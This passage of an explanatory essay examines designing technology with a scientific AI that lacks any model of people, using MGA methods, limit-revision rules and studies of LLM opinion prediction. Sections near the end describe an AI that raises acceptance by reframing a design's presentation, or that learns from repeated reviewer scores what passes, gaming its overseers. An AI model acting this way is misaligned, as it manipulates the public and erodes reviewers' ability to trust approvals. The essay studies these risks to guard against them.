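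For the maize, the system would search every species for useful genes. It would probably leave a harmless marker gene in place, because removing it takes an extra generation of breeding. It might even choose sterile seed, which helps stop added genes from spreading. It would not know from the brief that some farmers want to save their seed.

The measure in the vaccine brief is the number of people protected, which depends on how many agree to be vaccinated. The system would have no basis for estimating uptake, so it might assume that everyone offered a dose will take it. On that assumption, it would choose the more effective whole-cell vaccine for whooping cough, although at Britain's lowest uptake that vaccine would have protected fewer than half as many children as the milder one at high uptake.

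The system would still choose some publicly acceptable features for other reasons. Passive cooling can make a reactor simpler and cheaper, which was a main aim of Westinghouse's AP600. Spent fuel contains reusable uranium and plutonium, so a system told to value future fuel might design a store from which operators could retrieve the spent fuel. The system would be most likely to miss features that serve only a social purpose, such as keeping a decision open for future generations.

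### Rejecting a design and never looking for one

Developers could let the system work without knowledge of public attitudes and then discard any design that people would not accept. This is enough if the system has already produced an acceptable alternative. In the invented example with designs A, B and C, reviewers who expected people to reject A could choose B, the next cheapest.

The method fails if nobody has invented B. Suppose the system lists the 1,000 cheapest reactors that meet its brief. If one in ten is publicly acceptable, for reasons unrelated to cost, reviewers will have about 100 to choose from. But if people will only accept a reactor with an expensive feature that the brief does not mention, the list may contain none, because a system that minimises cost will leave that feature out. Extending the list to 10,000 designs may only add variations on the same unacceptable reactor.

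If the system designs a waste store to be sealed for ever, for example, reviewers can reject it, but engineers would still have to work out how to get the waste back out. That includes how to line the tunnels, how long the steel would last and how to free a canister from swollen clay. Swedish and French engineers have spent years on such questions. Apple breeders likewise had to find a way to cut out marker genes.

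A gap in the first search would matter less if the AI were fast enough for reviewers to explain what was wrong and get a new set of designs the next day. But somebody would still have to test the new canister or grow the new apple trees, and a reactor already under construction would be expensive to change. Reviewers would also have to notice when a feature was missing from every design, which is harder than objecting to one in front of them.

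### Why mathematics is different

Almost none of this applies to mathematics, because a proof's validity does not depend on opinion. *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* (2026) describes mathematical research as "largely objective and verifiable" and gives this as a reason to try out AI there first.

Mathematics is also the field where developers could most easily leave people out of the training data. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned chess and Go by playing against itself, starting with only the rules. *Advancing mathematics research with generative AI* (2025) describes a hypothetical "AlphaMath" that would learn in a similar way from only the axioms and rules of inference of set theory. A computer could check each proof, so the audit would not depend on what people find convincing.

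Human preferences have a small role even in mathematics, because mathematicians decide which theorems are interesting and usually want to understand a proof as well as know that it is correct. A system that ignored those preferences might waste effort proving thousands of dull theorems. Those theorems would still be true, whereas a reactor that the public finds unacceptable may be useless even if it works well.

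Much of basic science is closer to mathematics than to reactor design, because public opinion doesn't affect which answers are right. For example, experiments can show whether a predicted protein structure is correct. Acceptability matters once somebody uses the structure to make a product. The case for an AI with no model of humans is therefore stronger for discovering how things work than for deciding what to build.

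### Old attitudes in scientific data

The thought experiment assumed that the system knew nothing about public attitudes. In practice, developers would probably train it on scientific papers, engineering standards and regulations, all of which carry traces of what people once wanted. Kumar and Garrabrant call such traces implicit human models.

French research on nuclear waste disposal has had to allow for reversibility since the 1990s. A system that read this research might include removable waste packages in its designs. But without information about the protests and laws behind this feature, the system could easily mistake it for a physical necessity. If France later dropped the requirement, the system would have no reason to stop including removable packages.

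Regulations are even harder to interpret because they mix physical facts with decisions about what is acceptable. Suppose a system learned from US rules that a reactor needs a 16-kilometre emergency zone and that operators must keep radiation doses as low as reasonably achievable. The first rule reflects both how radioactive material spreads and how much risk regulators would tolerate when they wrote it. The second depends partly on a disputed model of the harm from low doses. The system might mistake both rules for fixed physical limits.

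Old attitudes also influence which designs researchers study. A system trained on engineering papers from the decades when refrigerator makers avoided flammable coolants would have found little research on these coolants and might have concluded that they worked badly.

Filtering would not completely solve this problem. A careful filter could delete every sentence about public opposition from a paper on retrieving nuclear waste, but the paper exists because of that opposition. A model can also learn a surprising amount from small traces. Rathi and Radford mention that GPT-2, an early language model, picked up basic French from short passages in otherwise English documents. Developers could remove regulations and everything influenced by them, but that would also remove much of what engineers have learned about safety.

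Another approach is to keep the human claims and label them with their source. LawZero, a non-profit AI research organisation, is developing a system called Scientist AI that learns from statements labelled this way. LawZero's *The Scientist AI* distinguishes, for example, "Newton has an apple" from a record that Newton said so in 1666. The rule on reversible waste disposal could likewise be recorded as a decision the French parliament made in 2006, which a later parliament might change.

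Scientist AI does model people, however. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* explains that the system's central component models the world without being trained to act in it, so that it has no goals of its own. *AI Safety* (2026) adds that the design helps the system evaluate people's claims and goals without accepting the claims as facts or adopting the goals. Scientist AI can treat a rule as somebody's decision because it has learned that people make decisions. A system without that knowledge could store a rule's date but could not explain why the date mattered.

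### Whether knowing public opinion helps

Human developers have always been able to find out what the public thinks, yet they have often misjudged it. BASF gave up selling GM crops in Europe two years after winning approval for its Amflora potato, and few Americans wanted Novavax's protein vaccine. In a large forecasting test, social scientists did no better on average than simple statistical methods. An AI that had read every poll might do better, but the human record suggests polls alone would not be enough.

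Designers can respond to a possible objection without knowing how many people will share it. Developers misjudged how many people wanted a protein vaccine, but the vaccine was still available to those who preferred it. ASEA-ATOM could not know whether an easily understood reactor would win public support, but it knew enough to try to design one. A human-model-free system would lose little by being unable to forecast public attitudes, but it would lose more by failing to propose such designs at all.

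Ignoring opinion can be an advantage when opinion later reverses. A US research programme that followed the polls might have abandoned reactors in 2016, when support was at its lowest. An AI without knowledge of the polls would have kept improving reactors, so better designs would have been ready when support returned. In the invented example, the AI would have kept working on A while the public rejected it.

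But the system would keep only designs that do well on physical and economic measures. It would discard C, whose only advantage is that people might accept it if they rejected both A and B. Not knowing public opinion therefore helps when an old objection fades but hurts when a new one appears. A human research group could get the same benefit by continuing to fund some unpopular designs, although its funders would have to disregard the polls.

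Knowledge of public attitudes also creates a danger, which the polls make worse. A system that must make a design publicly acceptable can improve the design or change how people see it, and the second is often cheaper. The company that described its uranium plant to Louisiana communities as a "chemical facility" did not need to redesign it, and the experiment with hidden names suggests that leaving out the word "nuclear" can win support by itself. An AI with a detailed model of public opinion could search through thousands of such presentations and pick the most persuasive. An AI without a human model could not, so the argument about manipulation also applies to technology design. The value of that protection depends on whether developers could otherwise tell if an AI had improved the reactor or only its presentation.

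## Supplying public attitudes to such an AI from outside

Developers could keep that protection and still get acceptable designs if people supplied the missing information. People could do this in at least three ways.

| | What people provide | What comes back | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits in the brief | Physical conditions based on known objections | The cheapest design that meets them | Objections that are new or have faded |
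| A request for variety | The extra cost they would accept | Many different designs to choose from | Objections to things the system does not represent |
| A separate opinion model | Predictions, which people check and pass on | Designs that take the predictions into account | Unfamiliar questions and changes of opinion |

### Writing limits into the brief

People can turn an objection into a physical condition, as the Norwegian modellers did when they kept turbines away from houses by ten times the turbines' height. A brief for a waste store could require that operators be able to remove any canister during the first century. The system could treat this like any other engineering requirement, without being given the reason for it, and would then need to work out how to free a canister from swollen clay. It could infer something about the people who wrote the conditions, but far less than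 it could from a library of human writing.

Where possible, a brief should describe the harm people object to and leave the solution open. For example, refrigerator makers' old rule against flammable coolants excluded some that a limit on explosion risk would have allowed.

Some public objections are hard to translate into technical requirements. ASEA-ATOM wanted a layman to understand why its PIUS reactor was safe, but a system with no model of people cannot judge what a layman would understand. Its developers would need to give it a substitute requirement, such as that the core stay cool for a week without pumps or operators. The system might then meet that requirement with a mechanism that only a physicist could understand.

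It is also hard to know where to set a limit. Lombardi, van Greevenbroek and colleagues (2025), in *Near-optimal energy planning strategies with modeling to generate alternatives*, point out that cost-minimising models can only treat such factors as strict constraints, although they are usually blurry. Developers can run the system at several levels of strictness and compare the costs, as the Norwegian modellers did.

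More seriously, a list of limits covers only the objections somebody has thought of. Before the dispute over Kostaive in Japan, few people would have thought to require that a vaccine's RNA not copy itself.

### When to revise a limit

A limit can also outlast the objection behind it. To decide whether to keep one, developers can compare what it costs with what it protects against. Let s be the saving from dropping the limit, and L the loss if they drop it and people turn out to object after all. Let p be the chance that people will object at some point when they can still stop the project. Then:

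```
keep the limit if   p > s / L
drop the limit if   p < s / L
```

For a limit that excludes A in the invented example from the first section, s is 8 and L is 108, so the builder should drop the limit only if p is below 7.4%. One favourable poll would not justify that much confidence, because p covers the whole lead time and service life. For a seasonal vaccine that the maker could replace the next year, the loss might be only 16, which would raise the threshold to 50% and let the maker follow current opinion much more closely. Builders can use the same comparison to decide whether a new objection warrants a limit.

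To find s, developers can run the system with and without the limit. If both runs produce the same design, the limit has not made it worse and needs no urgent review. Developers should first recheck the limits that worsen the design most.

Developers should make this comparison before every step that would be expensive to undo, such as fixing the design or starting construction. They should repeat it after a vote, a court ruling, a serious accident or a clear shift in a poll whose wording has stayed the same. The comparison is much easier if they record the objection behind each limit, its supporting evidence and the date. Fixed review dates also help, but they can be too slow on their own. US policy on mRNA vaccines, for example, changed within months in 2025.

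### Asking for designs that differ

People can ask the system for many different designs that cost little more than the cheapest, instead of listing objections. Engineers call this *modelling to generate alternatives* (MGA). Downey Brill proposed the idea in 1979 for public planning, where a model rarely includes everything that matters to the people affected. Brill and colleagues published a worked method in 1982, using a land-use problem. *Using modeling to generate alternatives (MGA) to expand our thinking* (DeCarolis, 2011) applied the approach to a simple model of the US electricity sector.

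The basic method has four steps:

1. Find the cheapest design that meets the brief, and call its cost c*.
2. Choose a *slack* e, the fraction of extra cost that people would accept.
3. Put a penalty on every feature of the first design, then search for the design with the lowest total penalty that costs no more than (1 + e) times c*.
4. Add penalties for the new design's features and search again.

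With w for the penalties, steps 3 and 4 solve this problem repeatedly:

```
choose x to minimise   w · x               (reliance on features already used)
subject to             c(x) ≤ (1 + e) c*   (close to the lowest cost)
and                    g(x) ≤ 0            (the physical limits)
```

Nothing in the problem refers to people. The method relies on the hope that, if the designs differ enough, at least one will avoid whatever people object to.

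Designs A, B and C cost 100, 108 and 125, so c* is 100. A slack of 10% allows costs up to 110 and returns A and B. A slack of 25% allows costs up to 125 and returns all three. If the public rejects A in year 10, a builder who asked for 10% slack already has B. If the public rejects B too, only a builder who asked for 25% slack still has an alternative, C.

The slack is therefore the most that people would pay to meet wishes left out of the brief. Lombardi and colleagues' 2025 review reports that researchers usually set it between 2% and 20%, with limited evidence for that range. In Norway, most of the restricted systems cost about 8% or 17% more than the unrestricted one. A slack of 5% would have excluded all of these systems, while 20% would have allowed them.

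Developers can allow slack on performance as well as cost. On the earlier figures, the milder whooping-cough vaccine was about 21% less effective after five years than the whole-cell one, so a search that allowed a loss of only 10% or 20% would have missed it. Developers should be more careful about allowing slack on a safety limit, because it could admit more dangerous alternatives.

### An example from Italian electricity

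Lombardi, Pickering and colleagues (2020), in *Policy Decision Support for Renewables Deployment through Spatially Explicit Practically Optimal Alternatives*, used MGA because they could not put every social and political objection into a model. They looked for ways to remove carbon emissions from Italy's electricity system by 2050. The cheapest system put 19.5% of the country's wind capacity in Sardinia, which has 2.7% of the population. It also needed a power line that would run at only 26% of its capacity on average, which local people might resent.

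The team generated 178 alternatives at each of three levels of slack. It then looked for systems that spread wind power more evenly than the cheapest one and kept every line between market zones at or above 30% of capacity.

| Slack | Systems that met both conditions | Lowest share of wind in the most heavily used region |
|---|---|---|
| Cheapest system | – | 19.5% |
| 5% | 11 of 178 | 10.2% |
| 10% | 22 of 178 | 12.1% |
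| 20% | 54 of 178 | 11.4% |

People who objected to a particular technology also had choices. New offshore wind, large batteries and synthetic gas production could each drop to zero with only 5% slack, though avoiding one meant relying more on others. Bioenergy was harder to replace. At 10% slack, avoiding 4 GW of it required 36 to 45 GW of extra renewable capacity and about 6 GW of storage. Solar power was the only technology that appeared in every system.

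The table also shows that the wider searches missed better systems. Any system within 5% of the lowest cost is also within 10% and 20%, so the wider searches should have done at least as well as 10.2%. They did worse because 178 systems are a small sample of the possibilities. Lombardi (2022) calls the number of alternatives virtually infinite and concludes that no realistic amount of computing could find them all.

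Human judgement guided part of this search. Only 50 of the 178 systems came from the general search for variety. The rest came from runs that minimised one technology in one place. The team added runs for technologies it considered problematic, partly because the public might oppose them. A system that knew nothing about people could run the general search, but somebody else would have to choose which technologies needed the extra runs.

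Newer work confirms that a small slack can allow a lot of choice. Lombardi and colleagues' 2025 review compared six studies of European countries, Europe as a whole and the western United States. With a slack of 2%, wind capacity could change by up to 47% of the cheapest system's total renewable capacity, and solar by up to 68%.

Researchers have also begun to involve the public directly. The review describes interfaces with sliders that let people filter the alternatives. *Human-in-the-loop MGA to generate energy system design options matching stakeholder needs* (2024) goes further by using people's preferences to steer the search. That should produce more relevant designs, but a scientific AI doing this would be learning what its reviewers like, which letting people choose from a finished list avoids.

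### Objections that the search can miss

MGA uses the variables already in the model to measure how alternatives differ. Many earlier energy studies treated a whole country as one region, so their alternatives could vary the amount of wind power but not where the turbines went. Lombardi and colleagues divided Italy into 20 regions, which let the search find an alternative to concentrating turbines in Sardinia.

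The same problem would affect some of the redesigns in the three histories more than others.

| Redesign | Would a search for variety find it? |
|---|---|
| A crab apple's gene for scab resistance | Probably, because the choice of gene is already part of the design |
| Fertile seed instead of sterile seed | Probably, for the same reason |
| A protein vaccine instead of mRNA | Probably, if it performs nearly as well |
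| Waste canisters that people can retrieve | Only if the model covers what happens after burial |
| A local right to veto a waste store | No, because it is not a physical feature |

If a model of a waste store stops at the day operators seal the store, a thousand designs may differ in depth, rock and canister thickness without any of them allowing the waste to be removed later. Reviewers could mistake this variety for a complete set of choices. Adding a variable for retrieval would solve the problem, but someone first has to think of the objection that the waste can't be retrieved.

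### Predicting opinion with a separate model

A language model trained on human writing might suggest objections or estimate how many people hold them. Developers could keep it separate from the scientific AI and decide which of its results to pass on. Researchers have tested such models mostly by having them predict survey answers.

The models do best on familiar questions. In *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, Morris, Leff and Enns compared simulated respondents with real polls. The simulation came within 2.1 percentage points on approval of President Trump and 1.8 on which party people would vote for in Congress. On newer or less prominent questions, it was off by up to 12.8 points. Increasing the number of simulated people from 500 to 5,000 reduced the error only from 6.8 to 6.7 points, and neither newer models nor live news helped. Verasight, which published the report,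 sells surveys of real people, so it benefits from such results.

Pew Research Center also found that digital twins, AI imitations of individual people, estimated public opinion poorly. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026) reports especially large errors for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. Pew's *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* reports that the simulated samples tended to exaggerate differences between groups and to make some answers look nearly universal. Such errors would be a problem for a vaccine developer, since views of mRNA differ greatly by party and a committed minority influenced US policy.

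Other results are more encouraging. Gallup is developing simulated respondents with the company Simile, and found the early results close enough to human answers to continue, particularly on topics similar to those in the interviews on which the simulation is based. *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (2026) tested four models on what people around the world believe about other people's willingness to act. Three of the models had training data extending past the survey's publication in February 2024, while GPT-4o mini's ended in October 2023. The researchers also tested whether the models were simply recalling the published figures.

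### Questions asked after training

A designer needs to know about opinions that nobody has measured yet. Surveys and elections held after a model's training data ends are the fairest test of whether it can predict such opinions, because the results cannot be in that data.

In one such test, Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* compared simulated data with polling averages from the same day in 14 races. The root-mean-square error, a measure of typical error that gives extra weight to large misses, was 8.3 points for the simulated data and 6.4 for the polls. The gap is modest and the sample small, but elections should be a favourable case for simulation because parties and candidates attract far more coverage than a new type of reactor would.

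*Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (Parikh, Cen and Podimata, 2026) compared five polls with predictions collected almost daily from nine versions of language models during the 2024 presidential campaign. All nine overestimated how many people had a favourable view of Kamala Harris. The median prediction was about 60%, 10 to 15 points above the polls, and two models gave figures well above 80%. Models with internet access were not consistently more accurate. Out-of-date training data cannot be the whole explanation, because GPT-3.5-turbo was among the least biased even though its training data ended in 2021. These models are now old, but the result shows that access to current news does not guarantee an accurate estimate of opinion.

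Language models predict survey answers better when researchers give them some real ones. In *Imputation of Public Opinion Data with Large Language Models*, Holtdirk, Ahnert and colleagues (2026) hid half the answers to survey questions and had six models fill them in, producing more than 5 million answers in total. Some of the data came from surveys carried out after one model's training ended.

The team then used the completed data to estimate how closely each opinion was related to political ideology. In the main US test, with answers removed at random, the strongest language model's 95% confidence intervals contained the correct value 76% of the time with no examples and 91% with ten examples from similar respondents. A standard statistical method reached 96% and used far less computing power. Across all the surveys, the language models at best matched the statistical methods. The language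 models may therefore help a designer get more out of a real survey, but the designer still needs that survey.

### Changes of opinion over time

Models have difficulty reproducing large changes in public attitudes, even in past surveys that their training data may describe. *ChronoCulture* (Saha, Khurana and colleagues, 2026) collected 10,360 pairs of survey results from 72 countries between 1985 and 2022. Each pair covers the same question and country in two different years. Six models had to predict the percentage of people who chose each answer in each year.

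The researchers measured, as a fraction of the scale's length, how far answers would have to move to turn one set of percentages into the other. They counted a prediction as accurate if this distance was at most 0.10, equivalent to an average move of 0.4 points on a five-point scale. They dropped the quarter of questions that each model seemed to have the least information about, so the results below somewhat overstate accuracy across all the questions.

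| Real change between the two years | Pairs with both years accurate, across six models | Median share of the change predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.03 | 54–80% | – |
| 0.03 to 0.10 | 44–66% | 60–95% |
| 0.10 to 0.20 | 23–37% | 38–50% |
| 0.20 or more | 10–20% | 26–40% |

The last column leaves out cases in which a model gave identical answers for both years, so it overstates how much change the models predicted. Of the six models, GPT-5.4 was the most accurate for both years at every level of change, but it predicted only about a quarter of the largest changes. The models also predicted noticeable change in about a third of the cases where opinion had barely moved. When Saha and colleagues left the year out of the question, more than half the time the answers matched an earlier survey better than the latest one.

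In *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026) found similar problems in four newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. They combined ten survey measures to track how far 40 countries had moved towards secular values and self-expression. When a prompt named a country but no date, the models' answers best matched surveys from an average of 4.5 to 7 years before the latest one. In the ten countries that had moved steadily in one direction, the models captured 45% to 68% of the typical movement.

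The models had even more trouble with reversals. Six countries had clearly changed direction, which gave 24 tests across the four models. The models reproduced the reversal, with at least half the real movement, in only four of those tests. This may be the most worrying result for a designer, because Taiwan's nuclear policy and US support for nuclear power both reversed within a decade.

A lag of about five years can hide a change in majority opinion. A model that described 2020 opinion in 2025 would have missed the 16-point rise that took US support for more nuclear plants above 50%. Daryani and colleagues studied broad social values, though, so the lag for a particular technology could be shorter or longer.

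### How large an error a designer can tolerate

A rough prediction is good enough if it is far enough from the threshold. Suppose errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 7 points, similar to the average error in the Verasight tests. Choosing A requires a chance of rejection below 7.4%, so the prediction would have to be at least 10 points above the threshold. If the threshold were 50% support, the builder should choose A only when the model predicts 60% or more. With a standard deviation of 2 points, a prediction of 53% would be enough.

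These margins cover only current opinion. A reactor that opens in 12 years needs a larger margin, and the tests of change over time give little basis for deciding how large it should be.

Comparing many designs makes the errors worse. If a system returns 178 designs that would all get the same level of support, and the opinion model makes independent errors with a standard deviation of 7 points, its highest prediction will be about 19 points too high on average. In practice, similar designs would share some errors, so the exaggeration would be smaller. Even so, developers who choose the highest score will tend to choose a design that the model has overrated. It would be safer to use the predictions to narrow the list and then survey real people about the remaining few.

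### What the scientific AI would learn

Passing predictions back also weakens the reason for leaving human models out. If people repeatedly send the scientific AI a score for each design and ask for a better one, it can learn what scores well. After enough rounds it would have a crude human model, and the reviewers' approval would be weaker evidence that a design is good. A written limit that changes once every few years gives the AI much less to learn from.

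In the transit example, about 91% of approved designs were good when inspectors wrongly approved 10% of the bad ones. If repeated feedback raised that 10% to 30% and half the designs were still good, only 77% of approved designs would be good. To get back to 91%, feedback would have to raise the share of good designs from a half to three quarters. Feedback might do that if most designs had been failing on acceptability alone, but not if the reviewers' main concern was a hidden engineering flaw.

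Developers can get some of the benefit with less feedback by asking the language model what people might object to, instead of how many would object. They could check its suggestions in interviews, then write a new limit or add a missing variable. For a sealed waste store, the model's answer would probably include retrieval, because its training data includes the French dispute. This does not require an accurate forecast, but none of the survey tests measured how many real objections a model would miss.

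People should also control how they describe each design to the opinion model. If the scientific AI wrote the descriptions and received the scores, it could learn to raise a score by changing the wording. A fixed form listing the same kinds of physical facts for every design would remove most of that opportunity. The experiment with hidden names suggests the form should include the technology's ordinary name, since the public will hear it eventually.

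Keeping the scientific AI ignorant of people is more worthwhile when flaws in its designs are hard to find by other means. Breeders can grow a new apple, test it and withdraw it, so they may do better with an ordinary language model that already knows why people object to GM food. A reactor or waste store might have flaws that stay hidden for decades, so its developers have a stronger reason to keep the AI ignorant, even if that means fewer rounds of feedback and a survey of real people before construction starts.
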